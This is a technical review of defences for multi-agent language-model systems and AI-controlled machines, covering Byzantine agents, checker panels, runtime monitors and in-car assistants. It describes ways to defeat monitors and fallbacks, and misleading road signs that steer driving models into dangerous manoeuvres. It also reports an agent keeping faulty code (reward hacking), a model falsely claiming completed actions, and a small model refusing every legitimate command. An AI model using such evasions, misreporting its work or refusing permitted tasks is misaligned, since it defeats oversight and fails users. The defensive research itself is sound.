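Computer scientists studied groups with hostile members long before language models existed. A Byzantine agent is a participant that may send any message, including different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of the honest participants to agree despite Byzantine ones.

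Suppose *n* agents must agree with no trusted party to count their votes, up to *f* of them are Byzantine, and messages may arrive late. An agent cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the Byzantine agents may never answer. Two honest agents may therefore act on different sets of *n* − *f* replies. These sets have at least *n* − 2*f* members in common, but up to *f* of those may have told each side something different. To be sure that the sets share at least one honest member, *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which gives

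*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A group of four agents can tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of seven can tolerate two. If a trusted gate counts signed votes, the agents do not have to agree among themselves, and 2*f* + 1 voters are enough for the honest ones to outvote *f* Byzantine ones.

Neither condition makes the honest participants' judgement correct. The vote of three with one attacker has an honest majority and still approves 19% of harmful actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that a classical protocol would give every machine an exact copy of a command to delete the only backup. The conditions also depend on the number of faulty participants, *f*, but don't include the probability of any given number. If one sentence in a fault log misleads seven copies of the same model, *f* is seven.

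### Six malicious agents in seven, or one in nine

Two studies of groups of language models seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents reached the right answer even when six were malicious, although the classical condition allows only two. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that a single Byzantine agent made agreement collapse among eight honest ones.

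Much of the first result comes from what Zheng and colleagues meant by "malicious". Their malicious agents used a weaker model than the honest ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4o mini, and were not told to deceive anyone. For each task, the team chose ten questions that stronger models answered well and weaker ones badly. Still, in the first mathematics experiments, the seven agents were right 63% to 71% of the time on average before exchanging any messages. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time. The team then developed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In its best version, a small program trained on right and wrong answers estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity, and the groups reached the correct answer to every question. An attacker who controlled an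 agent could report false confidence instead.

Berdoz and colleagues gave their agents a task with no correct answer. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those numbers. Even without an attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention possible attackers and in 59.1% when they did. Most failures were timeouts, with or without attackers, and the groups seldom settled on a bad number.

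In this test the Byzantine agents did try to prevent agreement, although they had to send everyone the same message. A classical protocol would have guaranteed agreement with one, two or three of them alongside the eight honest agents. The honest agents always had enough votes to end the game, so the attackers had to use their messages to keep the honest agents from converging. Unclear instructions to the honest agents may have helped the attackers. One line required all agents to propose the same number, which a single attacker can prevent, while another required this only of the honest agents.

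The studies differ in task, models and attackers, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran part of the experiment needed to find out in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They kept questions with correct answers and the 2025 method of weighting by confidence, but added attackers that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. They also tested a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and then revises its answer. The table gives the accuracy of the stronger honest agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven where every agent could message every other.

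| Questions and stronger model | Attackers | Sender reports confidence | Receiver scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A group can therefore lose correct answers when its members believe what others say about their own reliability. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol started with every answer right and ended with a tenth of them right. Changing the protocol prevented most of the damage, but only because an agent can judge whether a mathematical argument holds. The number game has no correct answer, so agents have no such argument to judge. None of the three studies tried receiver scoring on a task of that kind, so it remains unclear how much of the game's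 failure comes from the task itself. Receiver scoring also needs 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard the correct answer.

A mobile operator has problems of both kinds. Measurements can settle whether a component in cell 12 has failed, so agents can usefully check one another's evidence. If several settings would work equally well and the agents only need to choose the same one, ordinary software should choose it and a classical protocol can distribute the choice.

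### Panels of different models

The independence of two checkers is measurable. For each harmful or safe action in a test, let *F* be 1 if a checker judges it wrongly and 0 otherwise. The correlation between checkers *i* and *j* is

ρ = Cov(*F*<sub>*i*</sub>, *F*<sub>*j*</sub>) / √(Var(*F*<sub>*i*</sub>) × Var(*F*<sub>*j*</sub>))

The correlation between two checkers' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always fail together. For harmful actions alone, the correlation is about 0.47 in the example where half of the misses are shared.

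He and Yu use this measure to choose panels in their system, Semantic Quorum Assurance, which reviews changes that an agent proposes to cloud systems. The agent submits each change with a record of what it observed. A panel of two, four or seven models, depending on the risk, reviews both but cannot change anything. The members come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Each member signs a vote that is valid only for that exact change and record. A confident rejection from certain roles is a veto. A gate checks the signatures, the panel's membership and the vote before carrying out the change.

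They tested the system on scenarios that they had generated themselves:

| Reviewer | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than an agent reviewing its own work. However, its members all used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel included some of the most capable models, so the difference between 21.0% and 0.3% does not measure the effect of diversity alone. Other versions of the mixed panel give some idea of what each part contributed: it approved 14.8% of harmful changes when its members had generic instructions instead of specialised roles, and 3.7% without vetoes.

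These results give only indirect evidence about correlation. In a simulation based on the test outcomes, He and Yu varied the correlation ρ from 0 to 1. The simulated panel of copies approved 4.9% of harmful changes at ρ = 0 and 21.0% at ρ = 1, which is exactly the panel's measured rate. The simulated mixed panel approved 8.4% at ρ = 1, but its measured rate was 0.3%, which lies between its simulated rates at ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.25. The copies therefore behaved as if they always failed together, and the mixed panel as if its members' errors were nearly independent. The paper does not name the models, so operators cannot use it to choose which ones to combine.

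An operator can estimate how correlated two checkers' misses are by giving both the same harmful test actions. If each checker misses 10% of 400 actions, about 4 would get past both when the misses are independent, and about 21 when half of each checker's misses have a shared cause. This estimate holds only for the kinds of action in the test.

The tests of Semantic Quorum Assurance did not include a panel member controlled by an attacker. The design limits the weight of each vote, but a panel of two has no honest majority once an attacker controls one member. The members also read the proposing agent's evidence, so an instruction hidden there could reach all of them. The median review took 1.45 seconds for the smallest panels and 4.12 seconds for the largest. These delays are acceptable for a configuration change but too long for a robot approaching a person.

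### Verifiers that must produce evidence

A vote or a score gives the operator little to examine. Sun and colleagues built a verifier that must support its verdict with checks others can repeat. One model lists the claims in a candidate's work. Another lists the task's requirements without seeing the candidate's account, so that account cannot change the goal. Other models then choose checks, run them and review the results. Ordinary software calculates the verdict, and a check that could not run never counts as a pass.

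The test of the verifier used 36 sets of five attempts at computer tasks, each containing both successes and failures. The verifier ranked a successful attempt first in 30 sets, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only read the record of each attempt. A tie for first place counted if it included a successful attempt, which probably favours the verifier because its few verdict categories produce ties more easily than a judge's fine-grained scores. The verifier still makes mistakes where it depends on models. In two sets it accepted a failed attempt because it had relied on files that the agent had left behind, and in two others it rejected the only success after reading a requirement too literally.

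The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark's tests had missed. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to compute a property of small matrices, and the benchmark checked the program's correctness on only one matrix of each size. The verifier tried thousands of matrices and saved one for which the program gave a wrong result. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the program earns a good score without doing the task properly. It may have been an ordinary mistake, although the agent kept the code after its own testing revealed a similar failure. In either case, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on the saved matrix, without trusting the verifier.

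When the agent received the verifier's objections during its work, it completed 73 of 87 tasks instead of 63, but took roughly ten times as long. Each task ran only once under each condition.

An attacker may know how to pass even a repeatable check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which passing a check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim can pass, no matter what the model making the claim does. Random choice can provide such a limit. If a schedule must meet 20 requirements and violates at least one, a reviewer who checks one at random will find a violation at least 5% of the time, however persuasive the schedule's author is. A bad schedule would still have up to an 86% chance of passing three such checks, so checking all 20 requirements is better when feasible.

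Other checks are far more powerful. Freivalds' check, a random test of whether two matrices were multiplied correctly, passes a wrong answer at most half the time, so a wrong answer has less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent runs. A model judge has no guaranteed limit on how often it passes wrong answers, even if it is right 99% of the time on ordinary cases. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues do not count questions that only ask for clarification as evidence. The calculation also has to allow for mistakes by the person or program doing the checking.

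### Which kinds of diversity help

Checkers gain most from differing in what they can observe. In SINGED, no number of models comparing outputs could have identified the counterfeit, but one record of file and network activity could. Hard checks, which do not depend on another model's opinion, also contributed most in Ramesh and Huang's tests. A model from another family or with a specialised role can catch the first model's mistakes, and the Semantic Quorum Assurance results give some support to both. Asking the same model again, or adding copies of it, provides much weaker protection.

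Using different models gives less protection against an attacker if all of them read the same hostile text or run under the same stolen credentials. Before restarting the component in cell 12, the operator could therefore have ordinary software query the component directly and simulate how the restart would affect neighbouring cells. A model from another developer could review the request and those results without reading the fault log. An attacker who had only planted a false entry in the log could not directly influence any of these three checks.

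## How can a machine stay safe when its planner is not trusted?

A panel of models needs seconds to review an action, and a van or a warehouse robot can hurt someone in less time. Engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and vehicles use a faster protection called runtime assurance. Software monitors an untrusted controller while the machine is running and switches to a verified fallback before the machine crosses a safety limit. The controller can be a neural network, a language model or any other program, because the safety argument does not depend on how the controller works.

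### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new control software on running machines. It has three parts. A high-performance controller performs the machine's task but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will do, and often it only stops the machine. A monitor determines which controller is in use.

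The monitor lets the high-performance controller act only while the safe controller could still take over and keep the machine safe. If the monitor waited to switch until the machine was in danger, the safe controller might be unable to recover.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A neural network was the high-performance controller, and a classical control law was the fallback. The team first estimated the region of attraction, the set of states from which the fallback can bring the pendulum back to balance. While the pendulum moves, the monitor calculates an instability index:

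*I* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Here *x* lists the pendulum's two angles and their rates of change, and *P* is a matrix that the engineers worked out in advance. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index drops below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly, which could make the pendulum unstable. In one test, a push caused the network to drive the pendulum towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the fallback in time.

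The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control loop every 4. Over 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the neural network took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond deadline. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time. The network ran in an isolated part of the computer that had no direct access to the sensors or the motor, so an attacker who took over that part could not bypass the monitor.

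The pendulum's guarantee has one gap. A single bad command could push the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one, so the monitor should predict the next state before it allows a command. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. An attacker who controlled the network could search for a command that causes it.

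The same pattern can protect a group of agents. *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations work, uses learned agents as the high-performance part and verified software, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, as the fallback. A rules engine decides when to switch between them.

### How early the monitor must act

Suppose one of the delivery company's vans is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is full braking. The distance it needs to stop is

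*D* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*b*)

where *v* is the speed, *τ* is the delay before the brakes take effect, and *b* is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the van travels 10 m before it starts to brake and 33 m while braking, or about 43 m in total. The monitor must override the planner before the free distance falls below 43 m.

This guarantee holds only if the assumed delay and deceleration are correct. The last column below shows what happens if the monitor still waits until 43 m when conditions are worse than assumed.

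| Actual delay | Actual deceleration | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 43 m | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 53 m | 11 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 60 m | 12 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 110 m | 16 m/s |

Doubling the delay adds 10 m to the stopping distance, while a slippery road that cuts the deceleration to 2 m/s² adds 67 m. The monitor therefore needs a reliable estimate of the road's grip, or it must assume the most slippery road in the van's operational design domain. That assumption is safe, but on a dry road it would make the van brake for obstacles 110 m away.

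The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. A vehicle approaching at 20 m/s would cover another 77 m in the 3.8 seconds the van needs to stop, so the monitor would have to act when the vehicle is 120 m away. If the monitor measures the distance only twice a second, it would have to add 10 m for the van's own movement between measurements.

### Reachable sets and control barrier functions

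If the planner accelerates the van at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay, the van needs 49 m to stop instead of 43 m. Engineers can cover every such possibility with a reachable set, which contains all the states a machine could reach within a given time. For the van, the monitor would consider every command the planner could give during the delay, followed by full braking. It would override the planner if any of the resulting positions overlapped the obstacle.

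Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to calculate, so the software calculates a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists two drawbacks: the calculation takes a lot of computing time, and the overestimate can grow from step to step. An overestimate is safe but makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

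A control barrier function replaces this look into the future with a condition on the current command. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. Every command must then satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and *α* is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. When the machine is far from the safety limit, *h* may fall quickly. As the machine gets closer, any fall must be slower, and at the limit *h* must not fall at all. A machine that starts in a safe state then stays in one, provided the engineers' model of it is correct and some available command always meets the condition.

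For the van, *h* can be the spare distance, which is the free distance *d* minus the braking distance. Leaving out the delay for simplicity,

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*)

If the van accelerates at *a*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *a*/*b*). Suppose the engineers choose *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, measured per second. The condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b*(0.5*h*/*v* − 1)

At 20 m/s, a van with 40 m to spare may keep its speed but not accelerate. With 20 m to spare it must brake at 3 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 6 m/s².

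A safety filter uses this condition to find the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed, and sends that command to the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, contrasts such filters, which adjust commands gradually, with Simplex, which hands control to the backup. A filter stays closer to the planner's proposals, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its commands can jump back and forth near the limit. Because of these drawbacks, the 2026 comparison favours Simplex for machines with small processors and tight deadlines.

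### A guarantee that holds for any planner

An operator would like to replace the planning model without repeating the whole safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that this is possible under three conditions, even if the new planner is hostile:

- The planner has no way to reach the machine except through the monitor.
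- Engineers have shown that the fallback works in every state where the monitor might use it.
- The monitor works out a set of acceptable actions from its own information, and no action in that set is unsafe.

The last condition is stricter than testing each proposal on its own. When proposals are tested separately, each retry gives the monitor another chance to accept an unsafe one. If it wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its mistakes are independent, it has a 40% chance of accepting at least one in 10 unsafe attempts. This can happen without an attacker, because planners often retry after a rejection. If the monitor instead fixes a set that contains only safe actions and rejects everything outside it, retrying cannot get an unsafe action through.

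The monitor may still occasionally calculate the set wrongly. Wan and colleagues show that the chance of a safety violation over *T* steps is at most

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*<sub>*T*</sub> + *η*

where each *r* is an upper limit on the chance that the set contains an unsafe action at that step, and *η* is the chance that the engineers' argument about the fallback is wrong. Small risks add up quickly. A monitor that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so a risk of one in a million per step gives an upper limit of 3.6% an hour, even if *η* is zero. A monitor that calculates the set by fixed rules adds no random error of its own, which leaves its estimate of the machine's state as the source of statistical risk.

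A checker between a model and a machine does not by itself establish these conditions. Misra and colleagues' framework for chemical plants also separates proposing an action from permitting it, but they note that it does not have the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

### Reducing unnecessary stops

Perception Simplex, an earlier design for automated cars, shows how a cautious monitor can restrict a machine's useful work. Its safety layer uses a laser scanner and a geometric algorithm to look for obstacles that the car's learned driving model has missed. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *c*, where *k* and *c* depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The guarantee therefore covers low obstacles only at short range, which limits how fast the car may safely drive. The safety layer stops the car when it finds a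 missed obstacle, but it has no information about lanes, so it may also stop for an obstacle beside the car's path.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. Before it overrides the planner, the safety layer can report the obstacle and request a new plan. It can also use the lane boundaries that the learned model detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

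They tested the use of lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each result. In every run, they made the learned model fail to detect a stationary obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| With lane information | 0 | 7 |

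Lane information made the car much more useful without causing a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, neither protected system completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The team tested requests for a new plan separately in the nuPlan simulator, where the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one vehicle.

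Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use an untrusted model's outputs only if those outputs do not feed into obstacle detection. Otherwise, a single fault could make both the model and the safety layer miss the same obstacle. Lane detection meets this condition, and they argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. They acknowledge that if lane and obstacle detection fail together, their design can be riskier than Perception Simplex, because the car might only slow down for an obstacle in its own lane.

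An attacker makes a joint failure more likely than this argument suggests. The rule concerns only whether one output feeds into the other, so the same cause can still corrupt both. In the CARLA tests, both outputs came from one learned model that used the same camera and laser data, so one manipulated scene might affect both.

### Safe driving towards the wrong goal

A van can avoid every collision and still skip a delivery, enter a closed area or run out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor for such failures. It simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects the command if it predicts unsafe driving, a missed checkpoint, entry into a restricted area or too little fuel to finish. A fallback controller then keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

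Researchers injected faulty commands into 108 simulated runs for each method. Without a monitor, vehicles completed 44% of missions. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and the success rate stayed at 44%. The mission monitor raised the success rate to 73% and halved the rate of restricted-area violations.

The success rate rose from 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead to 72% with four steps, but eight steps raised it only to 73%. In separate runs without injected faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of workable commands.

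Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed missions. The fallback had taken over in all of them but could not rescue the mission, and 24 involved a failure of driving safety. The fallback cautiously slows the vehicle in its current lane, but nobody had proved that this would work in dense traffic. The framework therefore lacks the verified fallback that the Simplex guarantee depends on.

The commands in the main test came from a rule-based planner. In a smaller test of 36 runs, the monitor raised a learned controller's success rate from 28% to 75%. Tsai and Hariri did not test a language model or an attacker. Their monitor relies on a correct description of the mission, so an attacker who changed the list of deliveries would change what the monitor enforces. The monitor also cannot prevent harm that the description leaves out. For example, an agent could send the whole fleet to park across a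 hospital entrance while each van obeyed every rule about speed, distance and restricted areas.

This leaves a gap between verified control and unverified planning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, trace part of it to the steps that turn sensor data into a description of the world and decisions into movement. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, planning software that has been proven to reason correctly can still choose a dangerous route.

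### Checking behaviour over time

Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against formal rules. The rules often concern order and time, such as "the robot may enter an aisle only after it receives clearance, and must leave within 60 seconds". At any moment, the robot may have satisfied the rule, broken it, or not yet done either. Detecting a violation does not prevent it, so a safety system also needs a warning early enough for the fallback to work.

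*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes two roles for language models. As the monitored component, the model can suggest actions, but formal rules determine which are acceptable. As an assistant, it can translate written requirements into draft rules or predict what might happen next, for example that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian approaches a crossing. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor ignores it and uses only what it has observed. Ferrando presents no experiments and warns that querying a model may take too long for driving or medical robots.

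People should also review any rules that a model drafts. In Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentSpec, hand-written rules prevented traffic violations in every driving scenario, while model-written rules failed to do so in at least one. Even when a rule is correct, it may be impossible to check whether the machine is following it while the machine is running. Zheng and colleagues point out that this may depend on a future event or on something that no sensor measures.

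### The delay a language model adds

If the van had to wait two seconds for a braking command from a language model, the total delay would be 2.5 seconds and the van would need 83 m to stop. By the time the command arrived, the van would have travelled 40 m since the model last received data about the road.

Designers can avoid this delay by keeping the model out of the fast control loop. In their 2026 survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan describe the model as a slow supervisor that sets a target, such as a speed or a route, every few seconds or minutes. A verified controller then moves the machine towards that target and corrects its movement every few milliseconds. If the model answers late or not at all, the controller keeps the previous target.

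The model's delay then no longer affects the stopping distance, but the target may be out of date. A speed that was reasonable on an empty street may be too high a few seconds later, when children are leaving a school. The monitor must therefore be able to override the target without waiting for the model.

Du and Chan treat a wrong target from the planner as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. If the error has a known limit and the controller can tolerate disturbances up to that size, the machine stays close to its intended behaviour. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and say the field's main open problem is the lack of formal stability proofs.

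A limit estimated from the model's usual mistakes does not hold against an attacker, who can choose the error. Ordinary software can enforce a limit instead. For the delivery vans, it could reject any target speed above 15 m/s and restrict how often the target changes, because rapid switching between targets can make a machine unstable even if each target is safe.

According to Du and Chan, guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast loop. They are strongest when the model only writes control code that engineers verify before use, and weakest when the model issues movement commands itself.

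### Attacks on the monitor and its fallback

False sensor data can defeat a monitor that works as designed. If an attacker makes an obstacle seem 17 m further away than it is, the van's monitor will read 43 m when the true distance is 26 m, and the van will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming all sensors work correctly. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors of a known size, but an attacker may exceed it. A second sensor helps more if the attacker cannot manipulate both in the same way.

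Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve with poor information. Suppose that a road can be dry or icy, and that driving at full speed is safe only when it is dry. Then

*r* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

where *r* is the chance that the monitor allows full speed on the icy road, *β* is the chance that it fails to allow it on the dry road, and *δ* measures how different the two roads look to the monitor. If they look identical, *δ* is 0. A monitor that allows full speed on 90% of dry roads must then also allow it on at least 90% of icy ones. More careful reasoning cannot fix this. The operator has to find a better source of information, such as a measurement of grip, or accept a slower van.

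An attacker who cannot cause a crash may still trigger the fallback. Boxes left beside a road could stop every van that passes. A compromised planner could have the same effect by proposing only unacceptable actions. The guarantee that Wan and colleagues prove would not prevent this, because it limits safety violations and not the time a machine spends in its fallback. Slowing down instead of stopping would reduce the disruption, but the monitor needs more information to choose that response safely, and the attacker may falsify that information too. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Tsai and Hariri tested an attacker who tries to trigger the fallback.

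Some situations have no safe fallback. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a van that stops on a level crossing is in danger, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. The monitor has to act before the machine enters such a situation, for example by keeping the van off the crossing until there is enough free road on the other side. A mobile operator faces the same problem with a configuration change that would lock out its engineers. For an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending customer records to an outsider, the policy gate has to block it before it happens.

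## What do connected vehicles require?

A connected vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or a company's servers. Language models can do three jobs in these systems. An in-car assistant turns spoken requests into actions such as closing a window or changing the route. A driving planner interprets camera images and decides how the vehicle should move. A fleet agent runs on a company's servers and sends routes and software updates to many vehicles.

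In-car assistants and some driving planners are already in commercial use. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their assistants and that BMW has announced similar plans. In October 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began rolling out a driving system to customers' cars that includes a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text. In 2025 it followed with a model that also produces the driving actions. Carmakers have sent updates over the air for years, but there is little public evidence that any company lets a language model decide which vehicles receive them.

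General-purpose models, which are not trained specifically to drive, still drive poorly. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them steered a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The car could keep moving while the model computed its next action. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second, and no other attempt by any model got past halfway.

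### How in-car assistants fail

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested assistants on 240 tasks with a simulated driver, 58 tools and 19 rules, such as asking for confirmation before sending an email. In 100 tasks, the assistant had everything it needed. In another 90, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data, and the assistant had to admit that it could not do the job. The remaining 50 requests were ambiguous, so the assistant had to look up the driver's preferences or ask a question before acting.

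The main score is the share of tasks that an assistant completes in all three of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average, completing 80% of the ordinary tasks, 48% of the impossible ones and 46% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 completed 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% every time. Its most common error was to act before it had the necessary information. For example, it might check the weather before opening the sunroof in one attempt but not in the next.

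When a tool was missing, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it had not. GPT-5 more often left the missing step out of its answer. The simulated driver, also a language model, caused some of the failures. Its errors lowered the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points.

### A model that drafts and software that checks

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a verification harness for a competition based on CAR-bench. A harness is software around a model that controls what reaches the outside world. This one handles a request as follows:

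1. At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the written policy into rules, some of which ordinary software can execute.
2. The assistant's model drafts a reply, a set of tool calls, or both.
3. Software predicts the state of the car after those calls and works out what else the policy requires.
4. Another 25 fixed checks look for errors such as an invented identifier, a missing confirmation or a claim to have done something that never happened.
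5. A second model reviews the uncertain warnings. It cannot overrule the definite ones.
6. The first model revises its draft, and the checks run again for a limited number of rounds.

One rule requires that when the assistant switches on the air conditioning, it also closes any window more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are 0% and 10% open. If the draft only switches on the air conditioning, the software returns two more calls, one for each front window. If the draft also opens every window to 50%, the software predicts the violation before any window moves.

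The competition used 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each, and the harness ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| | All three attempts succeeded | At least one succeeded | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 50.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| With the harness | 53.3% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Harness, ordinary tasks | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Harness, missing tool or data | 70% | 100% | 90% |
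| Harness, ambiguous requests | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The harness completed 16 tasks in all three attempts and the baseline completed 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger for tasks completed at least once, 24 against 20, but a driver needs the assistant to work every time. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute the remaining inconsistency to the model, which writes a different draft on each attempt, and to parts of the policy that no executable rule covers.

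The checks worked best when software could look up the answer, such as whether an identifier had appeared in an earlier tool result. Software can also confirm that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but it can't determine whether the assistant should have asked. Ambiguity was not the only problem, since four of the ten ordinary tasks failed in every attempt.

The harness took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 seconds for the baseline, and used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). That delay is annoying for a driver who wants to close a window, and it is unacceptable for anything urgent.

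Nobody attacked the harness in this competition, but two of its design choices would matter if someone did. A check that crashes raises no warning. This keeps a faulty check from blocking good drafts, but an attacker who could make a check crash would disable it. If definite warnings remain after the last round, the model revises its draft once more, and the published algorithm releases that revision without checking it. A policy gate for door locks or driver assistance would have to refuse the action in both cases. Kirmayr and colleagues expect production cars to have a separate layer of fixed safety rules, which CAR-bench leaves out.

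### Who is speaking?

An assistant also has to decide whether the speaker may give the command. A driver may unlock the doors of a parked car, but a child should not be able to unlock them on a motorway. Afroze and colleagues wrote 202 such scenarios and gave each model the command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the available tools. The model had to choose among seven decisions, including executing the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation and leaving the action to the driver's own controls.

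GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash made the right decision in 83% to 89% of scenarios. Each wrongly executed two or three of the 161 commands that called for another response. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly executed 22. A smaller Llama model with only general safety advice executed none of the 161, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have carried out.

The test assumes that other components have transcribed the command correctly, identified the speaker and flagged any suspected recording. If an attacker fooled those components with a recording of the driver's voice, the model would base its decision on false information. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs. That software can read the speed from the car itself and refuse to unlock the doors above walking pace, whoever is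 speaking.

### Signs and commands that mislead driving models

A driving planner cannot ignore text in the scene, because road signs are text. An attacker can therefore use text in the scene for indirect prompt injection, without access to the vehicle's computers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about camera images and then chooses a manoeuvre. It also tested them on a small robotic vehicle, where the correct decision was to stop behind an obstacle. The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the attacker's manoeuvre.

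| Setting | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, images not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, images not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 8B | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 8B | 17% | 54% |

InternVL often chose the dangerous manoeuvre even without a sign, so the sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points in the first setting, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it read text better. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle might collide if it moved forward, then told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

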